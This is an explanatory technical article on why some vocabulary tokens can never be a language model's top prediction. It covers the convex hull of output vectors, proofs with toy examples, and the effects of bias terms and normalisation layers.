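# Tokens that can never be a language model's top prediction: the convex hull of the output vectors

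## How a language model chooses its next token

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a control marker from a fixed list called the vocabulary. At each step the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the simplest way to continue the text is to choose the token with the highest score. But a token can be in the vocabulary and never get the highest score, whatever text precedes it. Researchers call such a token unargmaxable, after argmax, the mathematical name for the item with the largest value. The cause is in the network's last layer.

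### From hidden state to probabilities

A language model splits a prompt, such as "The quick brown fox", into tokens, replaces each token with a list of numbers and passes these lists through its layers. The layers produce a vector of d numbers, the hidden state h, at every position, but only the one at the last position is used to choose the next token. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) shows that for this prompt, the last hidden state in Qwen-2 0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, gives "jumps" the highest score.

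The scores come from the unembedding matrix. It has V rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and each row is a vector of d numbers, the output vector w_t of token t. The score of a token, its logit, is

z_t = w_t·h + b_t

The dot product w_t·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The bias term b_t raises or lowers the score of token t by the same amount in every context, though many current models leave it out. The output layer computes all V scores at every step. For gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025, this means 201,088 dot products of vectors with 2,880 entries, or about 579 million multiplications per token.

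A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

p_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. The exponential function is always positive, so every token has a nonzero probability. It also increases with its input, so softmax ranks the tokens in the same order as their scores.

For example, suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of four colour words, d = 2 and no bias terms, and its hidden state is h = (1, 1).

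| Token | Output vector | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | (2, 0) | 2 | 62.6% |
| green | (−1, 2) | 1 | 23.0% |
| grey | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 14.0% |
| blue | (−1, −2) | −3 | 0.4% |

Some models transform the logits before softmax. Google's Gemma 4, one of the models examined in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026), applies a tanh function to each logit to keep extreme scores within a fixed range. This changes the probabilities but not the ranking, because tanh, like the exponential, is an increasing function.

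### Greedy decoding and sampling

After softmax produces a probability distribution, the software running the model picks a token from it. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest probability, which also has the highest logit. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Oakland University's *GPT-OSS*, a lecture on the code of OpenAI's open models, shows a short loop that can do either, depending on a setting called temperature. If the temperature is zero, the program takes the argmax. Otherwise, it divides the logits by the temperature, applies softmax and samples from the result.

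For the hidden state in the table, greedy decoding produces "red" every time. Sampling at temperature 1 produces "grey", the third-ranked token, about once in seven draws. At temperature 0.5, the gaps between the logits double and "grey" falls to 4.2% of draws.

A token that can never be the top prediction can still appear when the model samples, but its probability is at most 50%. Some other token always scores at least as high and is therefore at least as probable, and the two probabilities cannot sum to more than one. Meyer and colleagues likewise point out that a sequence greedy decoding can never produce has at most a 50% chance of being sampled.

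Developers of current models often prefer sampling. Alibaba's Qwen team recommends temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0 for Qwen3.5-9B, and Moonshot AI's model card for Kimi K3 reports benchmark results at temperature 1.0. Many sampling set-ups also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k highest-scoring tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top-scoring tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The Qwen team recommends a k of 20 or 40 and a p between 0.8 and 1.0. In the toy example at temperature 1, a top-p of 0.8 removes "grey" because "red" and "green" together have 85.6% of the probability, while a top-p of 0.95 keeps it.

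Qwen's settings also include a presence penalty, which can change which token has the highest logit. It subtracts a fixed number from the logit of any token that has already appeared in the output, and Qwen suggests values up to 2. Suppose h = (1, 0), so that "red" has a logit of 2 and "grey" has a logit of 0.5. If "red" has already appeared and "grey" has not, a penalty of 2 lowers the logit of "red" to 0, and "grey" then has the highest logit. A token is argmaxable if some hidden state gives it a strictly higher logit than every other token. This definition uses the logits as the output layer computes them, before any such adjustment.

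### How large V and d are

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its smallest version has hidden states of 768 numbers. Both figures are larger by roughly the same factor in three recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

| Model | Year | V | d | V/d | One matrix for input and output? | Output bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2019 | 50,257 | 768 | 65 | yes | none |
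| gpt-oss-20b | 2025 | 201,088 | 2,880 | 70 | no | none |
| Phi-4-mini | 2025 | 200,064 | 3,072 | 65 | yes | none |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2026 | 248,320 | 4,096 | 61 | no | none listed |

Kadav and colleagues took the sizes of gpt-oss-20b and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini from the official configuration files, and Qwen publishes such a file for Qwen3.5-9B. Other models have vocabularies of similar size: those listed in Raschka's online *LLM Architecture Gallery* for models from October and November 2026 range from 115,272 to 248,320 entries. The ratio of V to d varies more. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and a hidden dimension of 7,168, according to Moonshot AI, and with a vocabulary of 163,840 tokens its ratio is only about 23.

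These counts include rows that stand for no text. Qwen labels its 248,320 rows "padded", meaning that the developers added unused rows to reach a convenient size. Raschka lists one model, Inkling 2 Mini, with 200,058 tokens in a matrix of 201,024 rows, which leaves 966 spare. A spare row still yields a logit at every step, so it is a candidate for the top prediction unless the software blocks it. Conversely, a bug report on Moonshot AI's page for Kimi K3 describes seven markers, apparently left over from an earlier model, whose numbers run past the end of the declared vocabulary. Going by the configuration file, those seven have no output vector, so a bookkeeping error, not geometry, prevents the model from emitting them under any decoding method.

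The column on shared matrices concerns the input end of the network, where a table turns each incoming token into a vector. This table has the same shape as the unembedding matrix, V by d, and some models use one matrix for both, a practice called weight tying. They do this mostly to reduce the number of parameters. Thomas (2026), in *Building intuition about LLM parameter counts*, built a stripped-down GPT-2 with only the two matrices, kept separate, and it had 77 million parameters. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) calculates that sharing would cut the smallest model in the Pythia research family from 70.4 to 44.7 million parameters, but would cut models with billions of parameters by less than 5%. The reduction can be greater in models with larger vocabularies. In Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, the shared matrix holds 615 million, about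 16%, and a second matrix would add another 615 million.

Language models usually have a single unembedding matrix, but some designs differ. *onóna* (2026), for instance, scores the vocabulary with two matrices and mixes the resulting distributions. Each token then has two output vectors, so the vocabulary can no longer be represented with one point per token.

### Scores as positions along a direction

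Without bias terms, the logit of token t is the dot product w_t·h. We can picture each output vector w_t as a point and the hidden state h as an arrow from the origin. The logit is then the arrow's length times the point's position along the arrow's direction, which is negative for points behind the origin. The top-scoring token is therefore the one whose point lies farthest in the direction of h. A longer arrow widens the gaps between the scores and makes the softmax distribution more peaked, but it doesn't change the order of the tokens.

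The token whose vector lies closest to h can score lower than another token, so it is not always the top prediction. In the toy vocabulary, the hidden state (0.5, 0) is exactly the output vector of "grey", but "grey" scores 0.25 there and "red" scores 1.

Each argmaxable token has a winning region, the set of hidden states for which it scores highest. Meyer and colleagues plotted some of these regions for Qwen-2 0.5B. They took the plane through the hidden states of three prompts, "The quick brown fox", "https://" and "In a distant future", and coloured each pixel by its top token. The three hidden states fell in the regions of "jumps", "www" and the comma, respectively. A plane misses nearly all of a space with hundreds of dimensions, so a token that is missing from the plot may well have a region elsewhere.

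The toy vocabulary has only two dimensions, so its map shows the whole space. The regions of "red", "green" and "blue" are three wedges that meet at the origin. The wedge of "red" spans about 113 degrees and the other two about 124 each. Together they fill the plane, so "grey" has no region.

What sets "grey" apart is its position among the other points. Its output vector is a convex combination of theirs, a weighted average whose weights are at least zero and sum to one:

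(0.5, 0) = ½·(2, 0) + ¼·(−1, 2) + ¼·(−1, −2)

The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their convex combinations. In the plane, it is the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched tight around the points, including the band itself. Here the hull is a triangle with corners "red", "green" and "blue". Each corner is a vertex, a point that is not a convex combination of the others. A face of the hull is the set of its points farthest in a given direction. For h = (1, 0), the face is the single corner "red". For h = (−1, 0), "green" and "blue" tie with a score of 1, so the face is the whole edge between them.

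An interior token is one whose output vector is a convex combination of other tokens' output vectors. This is slightly broader than the everyday meaning of "interior". "Grey" lies strictly inside the triangle, but a fifth token at (−1, 0), on the edge halfway between "green" and "blue", would also be interior. So would two tokens with identical output vectors, since each vector is a convex combination that gives the other a weight of one.

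It takes at least three points to enclose an area in the plane, and at least d + 1 points to enclose a volume in d dimensions. A token's output vector can therefore lie strictly inside the hull only if the vocabulary has at least d + 2 tokens. Every model in the table has many times that number, but this doesn't guarantee that any vector lies inside the hull. For example, a thousand points on a circle are all vertices of their hull. Whether a real vocabulary has vectors inside the hull depends on where training has placed them.

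The location of the origin, however, doesn't affect the predictions. Subtracting the same vector a from every output vector lowers every logit by the same amount, a·h, which cancels in the softmax. Only the output vectors' positions relative to one another matter. Kadav and colleagues checked this on six released models with ordinary output layers and recovered the original distributions almost exactly.

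The basic question is whether there is a token that no hidden state h puts first, where h can be any vector of d numbers. In real models, a normalisation layer restricts which hidden states can occur. The question is the same for 201,088 points in 2,880 dimensions as for the four colour words in the plane, but the convex hull can no longer be drawn and inspected.

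## Why a token inside the convex hull can never come first

In an output layer without bias terms, token t is argmaxable if and only if its output vector w_t is not a convex combination of the other tokens' output vectors. The proof must show that a token whose vector is such a combination never scores strictly highest, and that every other token does for at least one hidden state.

### The logit of an interior token is an average

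Suppose w_t is a convex combination of the other output vectors, so that w_t = Σ α_i w_i, where the weights α_i are at least zero and sum to one. Take any hidden state h and form the dot product of both sides with it:

w_t·h = Σ α_i (w_i·h) ≤ max_i (w_i·h)

The logit of token t is therefore a weighted average of the other tokens' logits, with the same weights for every h. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so some other token always scores at least as high as t. This holds for any h, whatever network computes it. Adding layers, lengthening the prompt or training the network's layers further can change the hidden state, but t can't score higher than every other token unless the output vectors change.

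For example, the four colour words in the toy vocabulary have the output vectors A = (2, 0) for "red", B = (−1, 2) for "green", C = (−1, −2) for "blue" and D = (0.5, 0) for "grey". Since D = ½A + ¼B + ¼C, D's logit is always half of A's plus a quarter of B's plus a quarter of C's.

| Hidden state h | A | B | C | D | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | A |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | B |
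| (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 | 3 | −0.5 | C |
| (−1, 0) | −2 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | B and C |
| (2, 3) | 4 | 4 | −8 | 1 | A and B |
| (1000, 1) | 2000 | −998 | −1002 | 500 | A |

In the first row, for example, D's logit is ½·2 + ¼·(−1) + ¼·(−1) = 0.5. In the last row, the very long hidden state only puts D further behind the top token.

Because D's score is an average of the scores of A, B and C, at least one of them scores at least as high as D at any given h. No single token scores higher than D at every h, since reversing h reverses every comparison between two tokens. For example, A scores higher than D at (1, 0) and lower at (−1, 0).

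D is strictly inside the triangle, which also sets a minimum on how far its score falls below the top score. If the hull contains a ball of radius ρ around w_t, it contains the point a distance ρ from w_t in the direction of h. That point scores ρ|h| more than w_t, where |h| is the length of h. Some token must score at least as high as that point, so token t trails the top token by at least ρ|h|. For D, the largest such ball has a radius of 3/√13, or about 0.83, the distance from D to the edge between A and B. The hidden state (2, 3) has length √13 and is perpendicular to that edge, and for it D trails by exactly the minimum, 3 points.

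Whether a token is interior depends on the rest of the vocabulary. If the decoding software blocks A, the remaining points form a triangle with D as one of its corners. At (1, 0), D then ranks first, scoring 0.5 while B and C each score −1.

### Finding a hidden state for every other token

Suppose w_t lies outside the hull of the other output vectors. The separating hyperplane theorem then provides the hidden state we need. A hyperplane is a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it, such as a line in the plane. Sherstov's *Separating hyperplane theorem* states that if two convex sets share no point, and one is closed and the other is closed and bounded, then every point of one set lies farther along some direction than every point of the other, with a gap between the sets. Here one set is the single point w_t and the other is the hull.

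The proof can use a single nearest point, as in the course notes *Convex Separation Theorems*. Let q be the point of the hull nearest to w_t, and let the hidden state be h = w_t − q. This vector points from q to w_t, and it isn't zero because w_t lies outside the hull.

Take any other point x of the hull. The hull is convex, so it contains the whole segment from q to x. A step from q towards x, covering a fraction λ of the segment, can't end nearer to w_t than q is:

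|w_t − q − λ(x − q)|² ≥ |w_t − q|²

Expanding the left side and cancelling gives

−2λ h·(x − q) + λ²|x − q|² ≥ 0

Divide by λ and let it shrink to zero. What remains is h·(x − q) ≤ 0, so no point of the hull lies farther in the direction of h than q does. But w_t does lie farther, because h·(w_t − q) = |h|². For every other token i, it follows that

w_i·h ≤ q·h = w_t·h − |h|²

Token t comes first, and its lead is at least the square of its distance from the hull.

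The other three points form the triangle BCD, and its nearest point to A is D. The construction gives h = (2, 0) − (0.5, 0) = (1.5, 0). The logits are 3 for A, 0.75 for D and −1.5 for B and C, so A leads by 2.25, which is 1.5 squared. For B, the nearest point is again D, and h = (−1.5, 2) gives B a lead of 6.25. C is the mirror image of B, so h = (−1.5, −2) gives C the same lead.

No hidden state of the same length gives token t a larger lead. Since q is an average of the other output vectors, the lead over the closest competitor is at most h·(w_t − q), which is at most |h| times the distance from w_t to q. 苏 (2022) derived the same formula using von Neumann's minimax theorem in *Does Your Language Model Have "Unpredictable Words"?*. With a hidden state of length 1, A can lead by at most 1.5, and B and C by at most 2.5. A token's distance from the hull of the other vectors therefore determines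 whether it can come first and how large its lead can be for a given hidden-state length.

A winning token also stays first under small changes to h, because it leads each of the finitely many other tokens by a positive margin. The region of hidden states where it wins therefore has some volume, though possibly very little. The theorem doesn't address whether the network ever produces a hidden state in that region.

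### Ties and duplicates

The definition of "argmaxable" excludes ties. The doctoral thesis *Detecting and Preventing Unargmaxable Outputs in Bottlenecked Neural Networks* (Grivas, 2024) explains why. In a model without bias terms, every logit is zero at h = 0, so all tokens tie for first place. If a tie were enough, every token in such a model would count as argmaxable, and the definition would be useless.

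An interior token can tie for first place only when every token with a positive weight in its average also has the top score. For D, this means that A, B and C must all tie, which happens only at h = 0. A token on the edge of the triangle can also tie at other hidden states. For example, the fifth token imagined earlier, E, is at (−1, 0), halfway between B and C, and it shares first place with them at h = (−1, 0). But E never wins alone. If the hidden state changes slightly to (−1, 0.01), B scores 1.02, E scores 1 and C scores 0.98.

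When tokens tie for the highest score, decoding software still has to choose one. A program that chooses the lowest-numbered tied token would print E at (−1, 0) if E came before B and C in the vocabulary. A token on the surface of the hull can therefore be "unargmaxable" and still be printed. Under greedy decoding, a strictly interior token can be printed only if h = 0 or rounding creates a tie.

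Two tokens with identical output vectors are both unargmaxable, even if their shared position is a corner of the hull. Grivas gives an example with the output vectors (0, 0.5), (−0.3, 0), (0.1, −0.4) and (0, 0.5). At h = (0, 1), the four tokens' logits are 0.5, 0, −0.4 and 0.5. The first and fourth tokens tie at every hidden state, so neither can have the highest logit alone. If we delete one of them, the other becomes argmaxable. When both are present, a program that breaks ties by choosing the lower token number can output the first token but never the fourth. If every output vector is zero, no token is argmaxable.

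This is why the theorem compares w_t with the hull of the *other* tokens' vectors. A test for whether a position is a corner of the hull of all the vectors would pass both duplicates.

### When the vocabulary is small enough

If the vocabulary has at most d + 1 tokens and their output vectors are in general position, no token lies inside the convex hull of the others, so every token can come first. *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space* (Cover, 1967) defines general position to mean that no three points lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on up to the dimension of the space.

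Suppose that one vector were a convex combination of the others. It would lie in the flat surface that the other V − 1 points span, which has at most V − 2 dimensions, so that surface would contain all V points. But when V is at most d + 1, V points in general position cannot all lie in a surface of V − 2 dimensions, so no such combination exists.

Three points in the plane illustrate the condition. If they form a triangle, each comes first in some direction. If they lie on a line, as (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) do, the middle one can at best tie for first. Cover notes that when d is at least V − 1, every ordering of the points has a direction that produces it, so the guarantee covers the whole ranking and not only first place.

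The language models compared earlier all have far too many tokens for this guarantee to apply.

### Vectors of equal length

Every token can also come first, however large the vocabulary, if the output vectors are distinct and all have the same length r. When h = w_t, token t scores r² and any other token i scores r² cos θ, where θ is the angle between w_i and w_t. Distinct vectors of the same length point in different directions, so cos θ is less than 1 and token i scores less than token t.

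In *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023) applied the same idea to attention, the mechanism that combines information from different positions in a text. Attention scores a set of key vectors by their dot products with a query vector, so a key inside the hull of the others can never get the highest score. They trained small four-layer language models on Wikipedia, with eight-dimensional vectors. In the model that didn't scale its keys to equal length, 51% of the keys in the first layer and 32% to 37% in each of the other three could never get the highest score. Scaling the keys eliminated the problem in every layer.

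Eight dimensions is very few, and Brody and colleagues expect the problem to be less common in larger models. The scaled keys must also be distinct, because identical keys always get the same score and neither can come first alone. LayerNorm, which does the scaling, maps two vectors to the same point if one is a positive multiple of the other.

A token can be unargmaxable even if its output vector is only one part in a thousand shorter than the others. For example, 100 vectors spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 form a polygon whose sides are about 0.9995 from the centre, so another vector of length 0.999 is strictly inside the polygon whichever way it points. 苏 states the equal-length result for output vectors and adds that unargmaxable tokens appear only when the lengths differ a lot, which doesn't follow from that result.

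A token with a short output vector can still come first if the longer vectors point in sufficiently different directions. When the hidden state points in the direction of w_t, token t beats token i whenever |w_t| > |w_i| cos θ, where θ is the angle between w_t and w_i. The smaller this angle, the longer w_t must be to win in that direction.

### Position matters, not length

The length of an output vector is an unreliable guide to whether its token can come first, because length depends on the location of the origin, which doesn't affect the predictions. If we add the same vector a to every output vector, the hull shifts by a too. An interior token stays interior with the same weights, because the weights of a convex combination sum to one and so Σ α_i (w_i + a) = w_t + a.

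苏 gives an example with five vectors: (1, 2), (2, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The last vector, with length 1.41, is longer than two of the others, but it can't come first because it is halfway between (1, 2) and (1, 0). This is easier to see after subtracting (1, 1) from all five, which turns the first four into unit steps up, right, down and left, and the fifth into zero.

But a token whose output vector is zero can also come first. If we subtract (2, 0) from every vector in the colour example, A becomes (0, 0) and its logit is zero for every hidden state. At h = (1, 0), B and C score −3 and D scores −1.5, so A still comes first.

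The equal-length result therefore extends to distinct vectors that all lie at the same distance from some point a, wherever a is. Each vector w_t can win, with h = w_t − a.

Some researchers shift the output vectors to make training more stable. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that subtracts the average output vector from every row after each training step, which centres the logits around zero. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) shows that centring also changes the effect of z-loss, a training penalty based on the size of the logits. Centring alone doesn't change which tokens can come first, but when used with such a penalty it may affect where later training moves the vectors.

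After centring, a vector's length is its distance from the average of all the output vectors. This is a better guide than raw length to whether a token can come first, since interior tokens tend to be near the average, but it isn't conclusive. For example, the points (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 1) and (9, 0) have the average (2.25, 0.25). The point (0, 1) is only about 2.4 from the average, yet it has the highest score at h = (0, 1). The point (9, 0) is about 6.8 away, but it lies on the segment between the first two points, so it never scores higher than both of them.

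### From ranking paintings to "unargmaxable"

The geometric observation is older than neural language models. Cover's paper describes an art judge who ranks paintings by a weighted average of their numerical attributes. The paintings correspond to tokens, their attributes to output vectors and the judge's weights to the hidden state. Cover drew two arrangements of four points in the plane. In the first, the points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, and any of them can rank first under suitable weights. In the second, one point is inside the triangle formed by the other three, so no weights can rank it first or last.

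The part about last place follows because reversing h reverses the ranking. Cover used the drawings only as an illustration and gave no separate proof, since the paper's theorem concerns the number of possible orderings. Grivas points out that linear programming relies on the same geometry, because a linear quantity over a shape with flat sides reaches its maximum at a corner or along a face.

Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) brought the idea to language models in *Stolen Probability*. They prove (Theorem 1) that a word whose vector is interior to the hull can't have a higher probability than every word on the hull. The theorem doesn't cover the converse, that a word outside the hull of the others can come first. In the appendix, they briefly note that some hidden state can bring the probability of a corner as close to 1 as desired, and that a point on the hull that isn't a corner ties with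 others. They don't give the nearest-point construction that produces a winning hidden state.

Theorem 1 refers to "at least one word" on the hull, which can be a different word for different hidden states. Brody and colleagues relied on this theorem for their own result about keys. Their statement correctly compares an interior key with the highest-scoring of the others, but a line in their proof reads as if one fixed key scored higher than the interior key for every query. That is impossible, because reversing the query reverses the comparison. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) gives a simpler summary of what Demeter and colleagues proved, which is that a word inside the hull can't be the model's most probable word.

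The term "unargmaxable" comes from Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*. They preferred it to "stolen probability" because they wanted to know whether a token can come first at all, not how flexible the model's probability distribution is. They also wrote the winning region of token t as a set of inequalities, one for each other token i:

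(w_i − w_t)·h + (b_i − b_t) < 0

Each inequality confines h to one side of a hyperplane, and token t is unargmaxable if no h satisfies them all. Without bias terms, this is equivalent to the hull condition, and Grivas's thesis later stated both directions of the equivalence. The inequalities also cover layers with bias terms, where a token's position in the hull no longer determines whether it is unargmaxable.

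## What bias terms, bounded hidden states and normalisation layers change

The convex hull test assumes that the output layer has no bias terms and that any vector of d numbers can be a hidden state. A bias term can let a token whose output vector is inside the hull become the top prediction. If hidden states are limited in length or direction, a token whose output vector is a corner of the hull may never be the top prediction.

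### The condition with bias terms

With bias terms and no limit on h, token t is argmaxable if and only if

b_t > Σ α_i b_i

for every way of writing w_t as a convex combination Σ α_i w_i of the other output vectors. If w_t lies outside the hull, no such combination exists and the token is argmaxable whatever its bias. If all biases are equal, the two sides are equal for every interior token, so no interior token is argmaxable, as before.

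The condition is necessary because of the averaging argument from the case without biases. If w_t = Σ α_i w_i, the weighted average of the other tokens' logits is

Σ α_i (w_i·h + b_i) = w_t·h + Σ α_i b_i

If token t scores strictly highest at h, its logit w_t·h + b_t is greater than this average. Subtracting w_t·h from both sides gives the condition.

For the converse, we can use a formula that 苏 derived from the minimax theorem. If |h| is at most r, the largest lead that token t can have over its closest competitor is

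min over α of [ r·|w_t − Σ α_i w_i| + b_t − Σ α_i b_i ]

α ranges over all sets of nonnegative weights that sum to one. Suppose the condition holds. For weights that reproduce w_t exactly, the first term is zero and the rest is positive. For weights that nearly reproduce w_t, the rest is still positive, by continuity. For all other weights, the distance in the first term stays above some fixed positive number, so the whole expression is positive once r is large enough. Some hidden state therefore makes t the top prediction.

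Su then dropped the biases, arguing that a large r makes them negligible. This is correct for tokens outside the hull, but for an interior token the distance can be zero, and then the biases alone decide the outcome, however large r is.

### The bias as one more coordinate

Grivas treats the bias as an additional coordinate, so the logit w_t·h + b_t becomes the dot product of (w_t, b_t) and (h, 1). In the toy vocabulary, each token keeps its position in the plane and gains a height equal to its bias. If only D has a bias, A, B and C form a triangle at height zero, and D is argmaxable when it is above that triangle.

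A token below the triangle can't win, because the last entry of (h, 1) is always 1, never negative. With a bias of −1, D would be a corner of the three-dimensional hull but still unargmaxable. This is why, as Grivas notes, adding a bias gives a layer less flexibility than adding one more hidden dimension.

Suppose D has a positive bias b and the other biases are zero. D comes first when it scores higher than A, B and C, which gives three inequalities for h = (h₁, h₂):

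- D scores higher than A when 1.5h₁ < b.
- D scores higher than B when 2h₂ < 1.5h₁ + b.
- D scores higher than C when −2h₂ < 1.5h₁ + b.

Together they form a triangle around h = 0 with corners (2b/3, b), (2b/3, −b) and (−2b/3, 0). With b = 1, D scores 1 at h = 0 and the other tokens score 0. At h = (1, 0), outside the triangle, A scores 2 and D scores 1.5. Any positive bias makes D argmaxable, but halving the bias halves the width and height of its winning region. In d dimensions, it would divide the region's volume by 2^d.

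The winning region of a strictly interior token is always bounded. Without biases, such a token has a logit at least ρ|h| below the top token's, where ρ is the radius of a ball around w_t that fits inside the hull. If its bias exceeds every other token's by at most δ, it can come first only where |h| is less than δ/ρ. For D, ρ is about 0.83, so the limit is about 1.20b, which is exactly the distance from the origin to the two farthest corners of D's triangle.

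A token on the surface of the hull can win in an unbounded region. The token E, at (−1, 0), is halfway between B and C. If E has a positive bias b and the other biases are zero, E wins in a strip of width b that extends infinitely to the left, because moving h left raises the scores of E, B and C equally.

Grivas and colleagues counted how many rankings an output layer can produce. For four tokens in two dimensions, it can produce 12 of the 24 possible rankings without biases and 18 with them. In the toy vocabulary, D can rank only second or third without biases, and a positive bias on D adds the six rankings in which it comes first.

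A negative bias on a neighbouring token can have the same effect as a positive bias on D. Suppose A has a bias of −10 and the others have none. Since D = ½A + ¼B + ¼C, the same weighted average of the biases of A, B and C is −5. D's bias of 0 is higher, so D can be the top prediction. At h = (1, 0), for example, D scores 0.5, B and C score −1, and A scores −8.

### What Demeter and colleagues said about biases

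Demeter and colleagues proved their theorem without bias terms, but the models they tested had them. They argued that a bias can only change the stolen probability effect by a constant factor, so the probabilities of interior words remain bounded.

Adding a bias b to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by exp(b) in every context, and this constant factor can be enough to change which token ranks first. With a bias of 1, the interior token D has a probability of 47.5% at h = 0, while A, B and C have 17.5% each. An interior token with a bias still has an upper limit on its probability, but it may rank first at some hidden states.

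The biases in their models were small. In a 100-dimensional model, they averaged −0.13 for the words classified as interior and 0.02 for the rest. If D had a bias of −0.13 and the other three had 0.02, D would remain unargmaxable. These averages suggest that the biases did little to help interior words, but they don't show whether any individual word was helped, because that depends on how its bias compares with those of the words around it.

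### When hidden states can't grow without limit

A token at a corner of the hull can come first despite any bias if the hidden state is long enough. For example, suppose A has a bias of −10. At h = (s, 0), A scores 2s − 10 and D scores 0.5s, so A overtakes D when s is greater than 6.67. A shorter hidden state in another direction doesn't work either, because A scores higher than D only when h₁ is greater than 6.67. If the network's hidden states are never longer than 5, A can never come first, even though it is at a corner of the hull.

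If w_t is at distance δ from the convex hull of the other tokens' output vectors, and no other token's bias exceeds that of t by more than g, then a hidden state in the best direction makes t the top prediction whenever its length is above g/δ. Here g is 10 and δ is 1.5.

Grivas and colleagues limited every entry of the hidden state to between −100 and 100 when they tested released models. They did this partly because their linear programme looks for the largest ball that fits inside a token's winning region. Without biases, these regions extend to infinity, so there is no largest ball. The limit also reflects that networks don't produce arbitrarily large numbers. In the toy vocabulary, the same limit would leave A argmaxable as long as A's bias stayed above −150.

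Without biases, the box doesn't exclude any token. If a token has the highest logit at some h, it also has the highest logit at h/1000, because shrinking the hidden state shrinks all the logits by the same factor. Grivas and colleagues say this holds for any restriction that includes the origin, but the restriction must also leave room around the origin in every direction. If every entry of h had to be zero or more, the origin would be allowed but C could never score higher than A.

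With biases, the box can matter, and Grivas and colleagues checked whether it was realistic for two translation models in which they had found unargmaxable tokens. They ran 10 million sentence pairs through each model, giving it the reference translation rather than its own output as the preceding text. They then recorded the smallest and largest entries of the hidden states:

| Model | Smallest entry | Largest entry |
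|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian to English | −57.47 | 58.87 |
| English to Russian | −95.4 | 94.4 |

Every recorded hidden state was inside the box, and more than 99% of the extreme values were between −50 and 50. So in these two models, a token that can't be the top prediction anywhere in the box couldn't have been the top prediction at any recorded position. But at least one hidden-state value in the English–Russian model was within five units of the limit, so a much smaller box would have excluded recorded hidden states.

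The box is also far larger than the set of hidden states the models use. The hidden states have 512 entries, so a corner of the box is about 2,263 units from the origin. A token can pass the test because it is the top prediction at a point in the box that no sentence produces.

### RMSNorm keeps every direction open

In most language models, a normalisation layer comes just before the unembedding matrix and limits the hidden states much more tightly than the box does. The two common types are LayerNorm and RMSNorm. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced RMSNorm as a simplification of LayerNorm. It turns an incoming vector x into a hidden state h with the entries

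h_j = γ_j · x_j / √(mean of the squared entries of x + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and the model learns a scale γ_j for each coordinate. If we ignore ε, dividing by the root mean square gives every vector length √d, which is about 53.7 for gpt-oss-20b with its 2,880 dimensions. Before scaling, the possible vectors form a sphere, as Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) explain in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*. The scales then stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid centred on the origin.

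RMSNorm fixes the length of h in each direction but allows every direction, provided that no scale γ_j is zero. The input x_j = g_j/γ_j gives a hidden state that points in the direction of a vector g. Without output biases, the ranking depends only on the direction of h. The hull test is therefore exact for RMSNorm and the output layer together, meaning that a token can come first for some permitted hidden state if and only if it is not an interior token.

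If a scale is zero, the corresponding entry of every hidden state is also zero, so the test has to ignore that coordinate. In the toy vocabulary, setting the second scale to zero leaves only the first coordinates, which are 2, −1, −1 and 0.5. B and C then always tie, so neither can be the sole top prediction, and only A is argmaxable.

The constant ε makes hidden states slightly shorter, so they fall just inside the ellipsoid. According to *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026), ε dominates the normalisation only when the variance of the incoming vector is smaller than ε, typically about 0.00001. Finlayson and colleagues measured its effect in a 64-dimensional model and a 4,096-dimensional version of Llama 3. The lengths clustered close to the maximum in both, and more tightly in the larger model. Since ε doesn't affect the direction of h, it doesn't change the result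 of the hull test when there are no output biases.

The fixed length does limit how far a token's logit can exceed every other logit. This lead is at most |h| times the distance from the token's output vector to the hull of the others, and |h| is at most √d times the largest scale. Pappalardo (2026), in *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs*, found a cluster of output vectors in Qwen2.5-0.5B whose nearest neighbours are 0.00001 to 0.0001 away. With a hidden state of length 100, a token in this cluster could lead by at most 0.01. Such a token may be argmaxable in exact arithmetic but lose its lead when the computer rounds the logits.

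A token that passes the hull test may still never be the top prediction in practice, because the earlier layers may never produce a hidden state that gives it the highest score. As Pappalardo points out, the number of tokens that a model can never rank first may therefore be larger than the test finds.

### LayerNorm restricts the directions

LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the entries of x from each entry, then divides by their standard deviation. After the learned scales, it adds a learned offset β:

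h = γ ⊙ u + β, where u = (x − mean of x) / √(variance of x + ε)

The symbol ⊙ multiplies γ and u entry by entry. As Brody and colleagues explain, subtracting the mean projects x onto the vectors whose entries sum to zero, and the division then scales the result to length √d. The vector u therefore has only d − 1 free dimensions. *Attention Normalization Impacts Cardinality Generalization in Slot Attention* (2024) derives the flat surface that contains all of LayerNorm's outputs once the scales and the offset are included. Finlayson and colleagues illustrate this for d = 3, where the possible values of u form a circle and the offset can move the circle off the plane through the origin.

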